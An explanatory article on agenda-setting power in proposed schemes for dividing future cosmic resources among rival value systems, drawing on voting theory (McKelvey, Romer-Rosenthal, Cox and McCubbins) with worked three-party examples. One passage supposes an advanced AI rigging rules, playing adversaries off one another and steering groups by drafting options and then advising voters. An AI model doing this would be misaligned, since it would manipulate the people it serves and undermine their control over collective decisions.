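# Agenda-setting power over which value systems share in the future

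## What it means to set the agenda for dividing the future

Agenda-setting power is the power to determine what a group decides about, before anyone votes, bids or bargains. Political scientists have studied it mainly in legislatures, where a committee chair or party leader may choose which bills reach the floor. Several writers have proposed procedures for sharing the resources of the long-term future among rival value systems, meaning moral, religious or political outlooks that rank possible futures and could claim a share of resources. Whoever chooses the parties, the options, the order of decisions and the outcome if talks fail can shape the result, even when the procedure treats all the included parties alike.

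### What there is to divide

Almost all of these resources lie off Earth. The Sun gives out about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, according to *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, each with around 100 billion stars.

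If space travel stayed as slow and costly as it is today, nobody would need to decide soon how to divide the future. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could make that decision necessary sooner. Automated industry could spread through the solar system quickly, and the first ships to other stars would need to carry only information and machines that can build more machines. On Forethought's figures, accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take at least the energy the Sun puts out in a fraction of a minute. Star systems also appear easier to defend than to attack. If that is right, whoever arrives first could stay indefinitely.

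Another reason to act early is that bargaining is easier before anyone knows who will come out ahead. At that stage, most actors would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, whereas an eventual winner would have little reason to share. Forethought nonetheless favours delaying the allocation itself, through restrictions on grabbing off-world resources and explicitly temporary rules. Parties can do both by agreeing early on a decision process and allocating the resources later, but someone would still have to set the terms of the delay.

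There may be no orderly division at all. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights always rest on force, that a superintelligent AI would have more force than any state, and that a paper claim to a galaxy would therefore mean nothing to it. One reply beneath the piece grants that property might not survive, but says it could if AI systems keep following their developers' specifications and the companies and governments in charge have neither the time nor much wish to replace existing institutions. The dispute is unresolved, but agenda power matters only if AI systems carry out an agreement that people or their delegates have reached.

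### The main kinds of scheme

In moral trade, parties with different values make exchanges that each considers an improvement by its own values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an example in which one group keeps the Milky Way and another takes the remaining galaxies. An auction sells claims to the highest bidder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes auctions for galaxies in its "Plan A" scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In a bargaining scheme, the parties negotiate over a whole package. The forum writer tylermjohn wants a "bargain solver" to work out what superintelligent AI should do for a group, taking account of how strongly each member cares. Under majority vote, the option that more than half the voters support wins. In a moral parliament, a method for deciding under moral uncertainty, delegates representing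 moral theories bargain and vote.

A real settlement might combine several of these. As of August 2026, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) listed the right mix of democracy, markets and wise AI advisers as a very open question.

### Three parties and 100 units

In a simple example, three parties have 100 units of resources to divide and one vote each. Builders want as many flourishing societies as possible, Preservers want untouched space, and Devotees want worship. Each party cares only about its own share and values it in proportion to its size, so 40 units are worth twice as much to it as 20.

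The example leaves out some opportunities for mutual gain. Builders and Devotees, for instance, might both benefit from founding societies that flourish and worship at once. But Forethought expects such gains to be hard to find when value, by every party's standards, keeps rising in proportion to resources, because one view's best use of a galaxy is unlikely to be close to another's. The example is therefore a deliberately difficult case.

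A majority prefers one option to another when more than half the voters do. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) defines this for an odd number of voters *n* as support from at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them, or two voters out of three. The definition ignores how much each voter gains or loses. Suppose one plan gives the Builders and Preservers 30 units each and the Devotees 40. A majority prefers a rival plan that gives the Builders and Preservers 31 each, gives the Devotees nothing and wastes the other 38.

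Majority preference can also run in a circle, as it does among these three divisions:

| Division | Builders | Preservers | Devotees |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Z | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Builders and Preservers do better under X than under Y. Builders and Devotees do better under Y than under Z. Preservers and Devotees do better under Z than under X. This is a majority cycle, even though each party ranks the three divisions consistently.

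A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise vote. In a vote among Builders, Preservers and Devotees, the menu (the set of options a procedure will consider) might have three items: equal thirds, a 60–20–20 division that favours the Builders, and a 20–60–20 division that favours the Preservers. Equal thirds beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. If a 50–50–0 division that gives Devotees nothing is added, Builders and Preservers prefer it to equal thirds. But it loses to 60–20–20, which loses to equal thirds, so the menu no longer has a Condorcet winner.

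If any division among the three parties can be proposed, no division is stable. At least one party always holds something, and the other two can always propose to take it and split it between them. Stability in this example has to come from a limit on which divisions can be proposed or from some other part of the procedure.

A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and harms nobody. If each of the three parties holds 30 units and 10 are unclaimed, giving those 10 to either the Devotees or the Builders is a Pareto improvement. Once the parties have divided all 100 units, no Pareto improvement remains, because any gain must come out of somebody's share. This is true whether each party gets a third or the Builders get everything, so the test can rule out wasteful divisions but cannot choose among the rest.

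### Five choices behind any procedure

Before or while the three parties reach a settlement, somebody has to decide five things: who takes part, which options are allowed, what happens if nothing passes, the order in which matters come up, and which rule turns votes, bids or offers into a result. Agenda power is control of the first four. People who ask whether a procedure is fair usually look at the fifth, so it helps to hold the rule constant and see how much the other four can change the result.

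Setting the agenda includes deciding who takes part. In Plan A, the United States and China set up a joint regime for AI and later bring in other countries as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A value system can take part only through adherents with enough standing to represent it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. A coup or one country's dominance could therefore exclude some parties without anyone choosing whom to exclude.

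Setting the agenda includes deciding which options are considered. In Plan A's epilogue, people may sell their claims to space, and the wealthy end up with much of it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this result depends on a design choice, since a scheme could instead give everyone a share that nobody may sell, pledge or lease away. A ban on sales would also block exchanges that both sides want. The way the goods are described also affects the options. *Stratified Utopia* separates "proximal" resources, such as those near Earth or in the next million years, from "distal" ones, such as galaxies billions of light-years away. This distinction allows a deal in which one party takes the near resources and another takes the far ones. That deal is unavailable if the only options are percentages of everything.

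Setting the agenda can include choosing the fallback, which is what happens if nobody agrees. Suppose a deal needs the consent of all three parties, and that without one they race for space, wasting 40 units on speed. The Builders finish with 40 units and the others with 10 each, so the Builders will refuse any deal that gives them less than 40. Now suppose the fallback is instead a ban on settlement until all three agree. All 100 units stay untouched, which is exactly what the Preservers want, so they have no reason to consent to anything else, even though the ban might look like a neutral pause to an outsider.

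In bargaining theory, the agreement also depends on the fallback. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. If the fallback is a fight, each side's chance of winning matters. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two fully informed states should prefer negotiation to war and settle roughly in line with those chances.

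Control over the order of votes can decide the outcome. In the cycle among X, Y and Z, suppose the parties vote on two of the divisions first and then pit the winner against the third. If all three parties vote sincerely, backing the option they prefer in each vote, the division held back until last always wins. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023) recounts a 1976 theorem by Richard McKelvey that extends this kind of control to much richer sets of options. In parliaments, the order may depend on the speaker, the government, the sequence in which members submitted proposals, or a convention such as taking the most extreme option first. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) lists these sources of control and notes that, under one common procedure, even a Condorcet winner can lose by coming up too early.

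Order also includes timing across years or centuries. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* discusses an idea from the Plan A team to allocate resources in stages, with a tenth handed out at once, another tenth after 100 years, another after 1,000 years, and further portions at ever longer intervals. Later rounds could correct earlier mistakes, though a commenter there worries that people would copy themselves between rounds to claim more. Forethought suggests that the same bargaining formula could have a harder conflict to resolve later. People who want a few things badly might be easy to satisfy today, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants could grow in step with resources.

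*Which rule decides.* The parties might use majority vote, unanimity, an auction or a bargaining formula. The rule includes any weights, so a bargain solver that weights people's wishes by importance also needs a way to measure importance. Controlling the rule is a serious power in its own right, and the people who set the agenda will often have it too. The two powers also interact closely. In the example, the settlement ban gives the Preservers everything under unanimity, but under majority rule the Builders and Devotees could outvote them.

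### Votes, vetoes and persuasion

Voting power is the ability to change a result by casting votes. The three parties have equal voting power, since any two can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone. An agenda setter, the person or body that chooses the agenda, may have no voting power. In Ali and colleagues' model, a single agenda setter faces an odd number of voters and does not vote. A convener in that position who favoured the Devotees could get them 60 units by holding division Y back until last.

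A veto is the power to block an outcome. Its holder can insist on the fallback but cannot use the veto to propose something better. When the race is the fallback, the Builders' veto secures them at least 40 units, but to get 60 they need somebody to propose it and the others to accept. Gatekeeping, the power to stop a proposal or a party from being considered, is part of agenda power. It works earlier than a veto, and often less visibly, because nobody has to vote against a proposal that is never considered.

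Unlike persuasion, agenda power can change the outcome without changing what people want or believe. X, Y and Z can each win, depending on the agenda, while the three parties' preferences stay the same. In practice, one actor may use both. Forethought's list of abilities that advanced AI could amplify includes playing adversaries off one another, rigging rules and steering groups towards plans that benefit the strategist. A system with those abilities could draft the options and then advise the voters on them.

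In 1960, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" (quoted in Carpenter 2023). The three-party example supports a weaker claim. The convener can choose among X, Y and Z because they form a cycle, but may have much less control over the outcome if the menu has a Condorcet winner or if voters anticipate where the agenda leads.

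### Equal treatment of the parties admitted

Social choice theorists call a voting rule anonymous if it gives the same result when voters exchange ballots. Similarly, a rule for division is even-handed if no party's share depends on which party it is. Equal division meets this standard. With all three parties present, each receives a third of the 100 units. If the convener admits only the Builders and Preservers, each receives 50 and the Devotees lose their entire share, even though the rule has not changed and still treats the parties present equally.

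The result of an auction also depends on who has money when bidding opens, because every dollar counts equally. Similarly, Forethought warns that if every running copy of an AI had a vote, the fastest self-copiers among digital beings would end up with most of the political power.

The rule for dividing the future cannot correct the list of parties, because it needs that list to produce a result. A group could vote on whom to admit, but someone must first decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Robert Dahl held that in a democracy the people must have the exclusive opportunity to decide how matters reach the agenda, but this requirement still depends on a definition of "the people."

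Admitting everyone who asks would help the Devotees more than those who cannot ask. Forethought observes that chickens cannot organise or strike. People who never come into existence cannot object to that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain about servitude. Others would have to decide whether these interests are represented and who speaks for them.

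## Choosing the order of votes

An agenda setter who only chooses which proposal comes up next can still determine each party's final share. Suppose the Builders set the agenda for the three parties. The fallback starts as equal thirds. The Builders put up one proposal at a time, all three parties vote sincerely, and the winner of each vote becomes the fallback for the next. Shares are listed in the order Builders, Preservers, Devotees.

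| Vote | Fallback | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal thirds | 50–50–0 | Builders, Preservers | Devotees |
| 2 | 50–50–0 | 70–0–30 | Builders, Devotees | Preservers |
| 3 | 70–0–30 | 80–20–0 | Builders, Preservers | Devotees |
| 4 | 80–20–0 | 90–0–10 | Builders, Devotees | Preservers |

The Builders need one partner for each vote. From the second vote on, they choose whichever party has just lost everything, because that party will accept a small offer (30 units, then 20, then 10). At the end, the Preservers and Devotees would both rather return to equal thirds and together have the votes to do it, but the Builders never propose it.

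A setter can also lead the parties to a division that all of them like less than the one they started with. Suppose an outside convener keeps whatever the parties do not receive. Starting from equal thirds, the convener proposes 40–40–0, which the Builders and Preservers support. The Preservers and Devotees then vote for 0–50–10, and the Builders and Devotees vote for 20–20–20. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, but every party has gone from 33 units to 20, and the convener has 40.

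### McKelvey's theorem

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that whoever sets the order of majority votes can steer the outcome in nearly every case with two or more issues. McKelvey treated options as points in a space. One axis might be the fraction of reachable galaxies that anyone may settle, and another the fraction of settled worlds reserved for worship. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. The group holds majority votes between two options at a time, the voters vote sincerely, and the setter knows their preferences. Unless there is a point that no other point can defeat, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

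*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) dropped the assumption about distance. Voters need only have continuous preferences, with no two voters' preferences coinciding locally. An agenda setter can still reach virtually any point, including points that are worse for everybody than some other option.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains the geometry for an odd number of voters in two dimensions. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If a point x is not on the line, every point directly between x and its reflection across the line beats x, because the voters on the line or on the far side from x form a majority and are all closer to the new point.

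Feld and colleagues use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, to show how the setter can move the group outwards. If there is no unbeaten point, at least three median lines are tangent to this circle. Wherever x is, at least one of those three lines has x and the centre of the yolk on the same side. The reflection of x in that line is further from the centre than x, so some majority will accept a move outwards. The setter can repeat this until the group reaches a point that every voter dislikes. Once the group is more than two yolk radii further from the centre than the setter's real target, the target wins a direct vote.

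In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a group has an unbeaten point. In two dimensions with an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. This requires such an exact balance of opinion that a small change in one voter's ideal can destroy it. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the requirement to very large electorates, modelled as a continuous mass of voters. For any cone of directions leading away from the point, the voters who want to move that way must exactly match those who want to move the opposite way.

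*Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) calculates how many dimensions are needed for instability when preferences are smooth. Almost every combination of preferences lacks a stable point once there are two dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or three if it is even. With one more dimension, majority cycles run densely through the space, and majority votes can connect any two points within each of a finite number of regions. With two or more extra dimensions, there is only one region. Two dimensions are enough for McKelvey's chains of votes because they can jump across the space. Feld and colleagues note that the number of dimensions matters more if voting has to move continuously.

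A division among three parties already has two dimensions, because two of the shares can vary freely and the third is whatever remains. Each extra party adds another dimension.

### What limits a setter who faces sincere voters

Order matters much less when the options differ along only one dimension. Suppose the parties are deciding only what share of the reachable galaxies to leave untouched. The Builders want 10%, the Devotees 30% and the Preservers 90%, and each party likes an option less the further it is from that party's favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The middle party's favourite, 30%, beats every alternative in a direct vote. If the parties vote on two options at a time and the winner faces the next option, 30% wins wherever it comes in the order, so a setter who wants a different result has to keep 30% off the agenda.

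With more dimensions, how far the setter can move the outcome depends on the size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues prove that each sincere vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most two yolk radii, so *k* votes can move it by at most 2*k* radii, and not at all if the radius is zero. Moving towards the centre is much easier and never takes more than two votes. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure restricts the setter further because it normally brings in the fallback last. Whatever survives the earlier votes must then beat the fallback directly, so the limit is two radii however long the agenda is.

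Moving the outcome far from the centre also takes an unusual agenda, in which proposals swing back and forth across the space by growing amounts. A rule that each proposal must stay close to the last would largely prevent this. In a numerical example by Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and each proposal must be within 6 units of the last. A setter who starts 2 units from the centre can still move the outcome 2 units farther out in one vote, but the most the setter can add is about 0.6 units when starting at 10 units and about 0.2 when starting at 30.

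Real setters may also be held back because they don't know everyone's preferences or because voters don't bother to switch for a tiny gain. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, especially when there are many voters. That is reassuring for a large electorate, but less so for a settlement that three or four blocs negotiate on everyone's behalf. Feld and colleagues' bounds assume that each voter has an ideal point and prefers outcomes closer to it. That assumption fits a policy dispute better than a pure division, where each party wants more.

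### Voters who look ahead

Strategic voters consider how each vote will affect the next, and this can reverse the effect of a given order. Take the earlier cycle, in which X (60–40–0) beats Y (40–0–60), Y beats Z (0–60–40) and Z beats X. Suppose the parties vote on X against Y and then put the winner against Z. Sincere voters choose X and then Z. Strategic voters realise that Z would beat X but lose to Y, so they treat the first vote as a choice between Z and Y. Y wins because the Builders vote for it, even though X would give them 60 units, since choosing X would lead to Z and leave them with nothing.

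When options form a cycle, entering the vote last therefore helps an option if voters are sincere and hurts it if they are strategic. A convener who knows which kind of voters they have can still get any of the three divisions.

Voters' foresight does restrict setters who must fix the whole agenda in advance. The political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced the idea of covering. Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved that, with strategic voters and a fixed agenda of pairwise votes, the setter can obtain only options that the fallback does not cover. Such an option must beat either the fallback or another option that beats the fallback. In Feld and colleagues' spatial model, this keeps the outcome's distance from the centre within four yolk radii of the fallback's. Banks (1985),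 in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, showed that strategic voters may be unable to reach even some members of the uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers, and derived the exact conditions for an option to win.

In the three-party case, this protects the group from the convener who wanted to keep 40 units. Equal thirds covers 20–20–20, because any division that beats equal thirds gives two parties more than 33 units each, and so also beats 20–20–20. But it does not stop the Builders from getting 90 units, and against strategic voters they need only two votes instead of four. They can announce that 90–0–10 will face equal thirds, and that the winner will then face 50–50–0. The Devotees can see that equal thirds would lose the second vote and leave them with nothing, so they join the Builders in voting for 90–0–10, which then beats 50–50–0.

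The limit that Shepsle and Weingast found also depends on the type of agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected that earlier work assumed an amendment agenda, in which options are voted on in pairs and the winner moves on to the next vote. Real agendas, including many in the US Congress, often take other forms. When they allowed every type that common parliamentary practice permits, the setter's influence grew again, even over strategic voters, although some limits remained. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan, 2021) cites several other surveys and case studies in support of Ordeshook and Schwartz's account of how legislatures work.

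One alternative is to consider options one at a time and adopt the first that wins a majority. Miller showed that strategic voters using this procedure choose an option from the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members all beat everything outside it. In McKelvey's setting, if every point is beaten by another, the top cycle is practically the whole space.

Horan also points out that no agenda with more than two options can treat them all alike. When strategic voters use an amendment agenda, there is always one option that can win only if it beats every other option directly. When they consider options one at a time, there are two such options. A convener therefore cannot make the order neutral in majority votes of this kind with more than two options.

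All of these setters have a monopoly on proposals. In *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) instead let any voter add an option, and everyone anticipates what others might add next. This makes the range of possible outcomes much narrower. For example, if one option beats all the others and the voting rule always selects such an option when it is available, every equilibrium agenda includes it.

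### Proposals made in real time

A committee chair can often wait to see how one vote goes before deciding what to propose next. Ali and colleagues model an agenda setter with this freedom. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the setter makes a proposal, the voters choose between it and the current fallback, and the winner becomes the new fallback. The fallback that remains after the last round takes effect. The voters are strategic, and the setter does not vote. The setter also cannot make binding promises about later proposals, which could be a handicap because voters know that the setter will take any advantage that later rounds offer.

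Their main example has four options and three voters:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Majorities of the three voters prefer w to x, x to y and y to z, but all three prefer z to w. The fallback is z, the setter's worst option. If the voters voted sincerely, the setter could propose y, then x, then w, and win every vote. If they voted strategically and the setter had to fix an amendment agenda in advance, the setter could get x at best, because z covers w.

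Now suppose there are three rounds and the setter can choose each proposal as the voting unfolds. Working backwards is the easiest way to see what happens.

- **Last round.** The setter proposes the best option that can pass. If the fallback is z, this is y, since a majority prefers z to both w and x. If the fallback is y, the setter can get x, and if it is x, the setter can get w.
- **Two rounds left, with z as the fallback.** The setter proposes y. If the voters reject it, they will get y in the last round anyway. If they accept it, the last round will take them to x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they accept.
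- **Three rounds left, with z as the fallback.** The setter again proposes y. Rejecting it leaves two rounds that start from z, which end at x. Accepting it leaves two rounds that start from y, which end at w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept.

Voters 1 and 3 go on to approve x and then w. Voter 1 first votes for y, their worst option, because they expect it to lead to w. All three voters would have preferred to stay at z, but everyone knows from the start that voters 2 and 3 would vote to replace z with y in the last round.

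Ali and colleagues call a decision problem manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. Their main theorem is that, with enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium and from any original fallback if and only if the problem is manipulable. If the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, the number of rounds needed is at most one less than the number of options. If the options are continuous, the setter can get as close as they like to their favourite with enough rounds, provided voters break ties consistently.

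Manipulability would fail if a majority in the example preferred x to both w and z. The setter likes only w better than x, and a majority would refuse to move from x to w. The group would go from z to x and stay there, however many rounds remained.

The details of the procedure matter much less when the setter can respond to each vote than when the agenda is fixed. The outcome is the same whether passing a proposal ends the debate or makes that proposal the next fallback. Foresight may not help voters much either. In the four-option example, sincere and strategic voters both end up at w. Ali and colleagues suspect that if people look only a few steps ahead, as laboratory subjects might, the result would depend on exactly how their foresight is limited.

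### Bundling issues and adding payments

Ali and colleagues prove that manipulability almost always holds when there are at least three dimensions and everyone prefers points closer to their ideal. From any point other than the setter's ideal, a small step at right angles to the direction of that ideal leaves the setter almost as well off. In three dimensions these sideways steps form a plane, and unless four ideal points lie in a single plane, some majority of voters will favour one of the directions in it. The setter can propose a step in that direction, tilted slightly towards the setter's own ideal, and if the step is short enough, the setter and the majority both gain.

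The setter can keep doing this even if the voters largely agree and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. Fewer dimensions give voters more protection. In one dimension, the setter cannot improve on any point between their own ideal and the median voter's. In two, the setter cannot always find an improvement whenever their ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose.

This gives agenda setters a reason to bundle issues. Adding a third issue can help them even if the fallback on that issue is already exactly what they want. A convener who is losing an argument about how much space to leave untouched might propose a package that also covers the rights of digital minds and the rules for travel between stars. The package might be a sensible way to find compromises, but it would also give the convener more control.

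The setter's job is even easier if proposals can include transfers of money or resources, because the setter can then manipulate any decision under any voting rule that gives no voter a veto. As long as one voter has something left to lose, the setter can take some of it and make everyone else better off. If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, the setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any threshold up to two-thirds, while a rule that requires eight votes out of nine could require up to nine rounds. Unanimity blocks the method because the voter who would lose can reject the proposal.

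A version of the three-party example shows how this works when everyone looks ahead. Suppose the Builders both propose and vote, shares come in whole units, and two rounds remain, with 34–33–33 as the fallback. If the first proposal fails, everyone expects the Builders to win over the Preservers in the last round by offering them one extra unit, which would produce 66–34–0.

The Builders therefore propose 66–34–0 immediately. The Preservers vote against it, even though it would raise their share, because they know that once it becomes the fallback, the Builders will offer the Devotees 1 unit and take the other 99. The Devotees vote for it, even though it gives them nothing, because passing it will lead to 1 unit for them in the next round and rejecting it will lead to none. The final division is 99–0–1.

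Results like this can depend on how indifferent voters vote. Ali and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which indifferent voters support the setter only in the last two rounds. In that equilibrium, one of the three voters keeps a share no matter how many rounds there are.

### Deadlines

In the last round, the setter can make a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer because nobody can reopen the matter afterwards. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) studied similar models with no last round and found that agenda power is much weaker, as did Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014).

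In Anesi and Seidmann's model, talks end when the setter proposes the existing fallback or the voters reject a proposal. With the same four options, a group that reached x would go on to w, because the setter would propose w and voters 1 and 3 would accept it. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer y to w, so if y is the fallback, they will reject x to avoid ending up at w. A group that starts from z moves to y and stops there, which gives the setter their third choice instead of their first.

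Ali and colleagues find that, for any finite list of options without ties, the setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with an unlimited number. Setters may therefore want to create a deadline where none exists. They could declare a crisis, or attach the issue to another issue that already has a deadline, such as raising the US debt ceiling. The deadline can appear late. If payments are possible and a simple majority decides, the setter needs only three rounds' notice.

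Whether a division of the future has a deadline depends on how easily people could reopen it. An agreement that must be in place before the first interstellar probes leave has a deadline, because nobody could recall the probes. Allocating resources in stages would leave some decisions to later voters. But each stage could have its own last round, and whoever controlled the agenda then could take advantage of it.

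Voters could also try to protect themselves by forming a bloc. If the Preservers and Devotees could bind themselves to reject any plan that gave either of them less than a third, the Builders could not get more than a third. But the Builders can offer either party half of everything for breaking the pact. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs would weaken a setter, and what would happen if a committee with its own internal rules controlled the agenda.

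## Gatekeeping and take-it-or-leave-it offers

When the options lie along a single dimension, a setter who wants something other than the middle party's favourite has to keep that favourite from coming to a vote. The setter can do this by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the others may accept or reject but not amend, or by gatekeeping, which means refusing to let any proposal come up.

### One offer against a fixed fallback

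*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a town that votes on a public budget. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants spending to be as high as possible and proposes a level. Residents vote once. If they reject the proposal, spending goes to a level fixed by law, which the official cannot change. Everyone votes, and the official knows what everyone wants.

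Suppose spending can run from 0 to 100, the median voter wants 50, and the fallback is 30. Suppose too that preferences are symmetric, so a voter dislikes 10 units too many as much as 10 too few. The fallback is 20 units below the median voter's ideal, so that voter will accept anything up to 70, which is 20 units above the ideal. Everyone who wants more than 50 is also closer to 70 than to 30, so an offer of 70 passes. In general, if the median voter wants *m* and the fallback *q* is lower, the highest offer that passes is 2*m* − *q*.

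| Fallback | Highest offer that passes |
|---|---|
| 45 | 55 |
| 30 | 70 |
| 0 | 100 |

A worse fallback gives the setter more power. In all three cases the median voter ends up no better off than under the fallback, although 50 would have won if anyone else could have proposed it. If the fallback is 50 or more, the setter can gain nothing, because a majority would oppose any increase. A setter who wanted 60 would propose 60, even if 100 could pass.

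Romer and Rosenthal show that a lower fallback helps the setter whenever preferences are single-peaked, even if they are not symmetric. Anyone who prefers an offer of 70 to a fallback of 30 must want more than 30, and so will like a fallback of 10 even less. The setter therefore never loses a vote when the fallback is lowered. But the exact formula requires symmetry, and without it someone other than the median voter may cast the deciding vote.

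The fallback can also be bad for reasons unrelated to the amount on offer. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, which it would have to demolish. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Voters can even be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them, because they would then still have the service if they rejected a proposal.

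### What a committee can protect

A gatekeeping committee's power depends on what happens after it lets a bill through. The full legislature can amend the bill under an open rule, but can only accept or reject it under a closed rule. In 1983 Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed how a committee should respond to the risk of amendment. Shepsle and Weingast explain in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) that a committee may end up worse off by releasing a bill under an open rule than by doing nothing.

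Suppose the committee wants 80 and the legislature's median member wants 50, again with symmetric preferences. The table shows where policy ends up under three procedures. In the last one, the committee cannot stop a bill from coming up but can veto the amended version.

| Existing policy | Gatekeeping, open rule | Gatekeeping, closed rule | Open rule, then committee veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
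| 45 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 70 |

Under the open rule, the legislature will amend any bill to 50, so the committee releases a bill only if it prefers 50 to the existing policy. This protects every existing policy above 50. Under the closed rule, the committee can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it protects only policies between 50 and 80 and moves the rest towards its own ideal.

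When the existing policy is 90, the committee and a majority of the legislature would both prefer 80. Yet nothing changes under the open rule, because the committee knows the legislature would amend a bill for 80 to 50. If the committee instead has a veto at the end, the legislature can take up the issue and settle on 70, the lowest figure the committee will accept. That makes the majority better off and the committee no worse off.

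### One issue at a time

Rules about which issues a group may consider together can also create stability where McKelvey's theorem would predict none. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle 1979) considers a group that votes on one dimension at a time. The group adopts the median voter's ideal on the first dimension, does the same on the second, and then stops. Political scientists call the result a structure-induced equilibrium because it depends on the rules as well as on what the voters want.

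For example, the three parties might vote first on what share of the reachable galaxies to leave untouched and then on what share of settled worlds to reserve for worship. The Builders want 10% for each. The Devotees want 30% untouched and 90% for worship, and the Preservers want 90% untouched and 20% for worship. The medians are 30% untouched and 20% for worship. If each party prefers whichever package is closer to its ideal, the Builders and Preservers would both prefer 31% untouched and 14% for worship. But neither change can pass by itself, because the Builders and Devotees would vote against leaving more galaxies untouched, and the Preservers and Devotees would vote against reserving fewer worlds for worship.

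The outcome is stable only because somebody keeps that package off the agenda. Blocking the package is the opposite of bundling issues, and it also protects the group from an agenda setter who would use a series of packages to lead it to an extreme outcome.

Voting on one share at a time works badly for a pure division of resources. If the Builders' share comes up first, the other two parties have an incentive to set it at zero, since that leaves more for them.

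### Parties that keep bills off the floor

A majority party can act as a gatekeeper for a whole legislature. *Setting the Agenda*, by Cox and McCubbins, argues that the majority party in the US House of Representatives gets much of its power from deciding which existing policies come up for change. The party controls this through the speaker, committee chairs and the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor.

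Suppose the House's median member wants 50 on each of four issues, and current policies are at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Any bill that reaches the floor moves policy to 50. The majority party's own median member wants 30 on every issue, so they prefer 20 and 40 to 50. If the party blocks bills on those two issues and allows the others, the policies end up at 20, 40, 50 and 50. The average falls from 50 to 40, although the House's median member got what they wanted in every vote held.

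The party did not have to make anyone vote against their views on those bills, although Cox and McCubbins note that it does have to win the procedural votes that block the others. The party would also allow some moves in the other direction. For instance, most of the party would prefer a policy at 50 to one at 5, because 50 is closer to 30.

Dennis Hastert, then the Republican speaker, said in 2003 that he was uncomfortable scheduling controversial legislation without first knowing he had the votes on his own side, according to *Setting the Agenda*. The rules that made this control possible date largely from Thomas Brackett Reed, a speaker who thought the best system was for one party to govern and the other to watch. Cox and McCubbins studied votes on final passage from 1877 to 1998. According to Wikisum's *Setting the agenda*, after the House permanently adopted Reed's rules in 1894, more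 than 80% of the bills that reached final passage in a typical Congress would have moved policy towards the majority party. A majority party that blocked bills it opposed would produce this result, but one that was good at promoting its own bills could produce a similar figure.

Cox and McCubbins expect the balance between blocking and proposing to depend on how much a coalition's members agree. Like-minded members can trust one another with the power to propose. Members who disagree will want more vetoes, and the coalition will then be better at preserving existing policies than at changing them. A broad coalition of value systems in charge of space might therefore easily keep its initial rules, even if few members would have chosen them.

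### How common is a pure right to block?

Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel object that models of gatekeeping describe something that hardly exists. They prove that, in a setting like the committee example, giving an actor an ordinary veto is Pareto superior to giving it a gatekeeping right, so it is hard to see why a group would choose gatekeeping. They also surveyed government institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights were rare or nonexistent.

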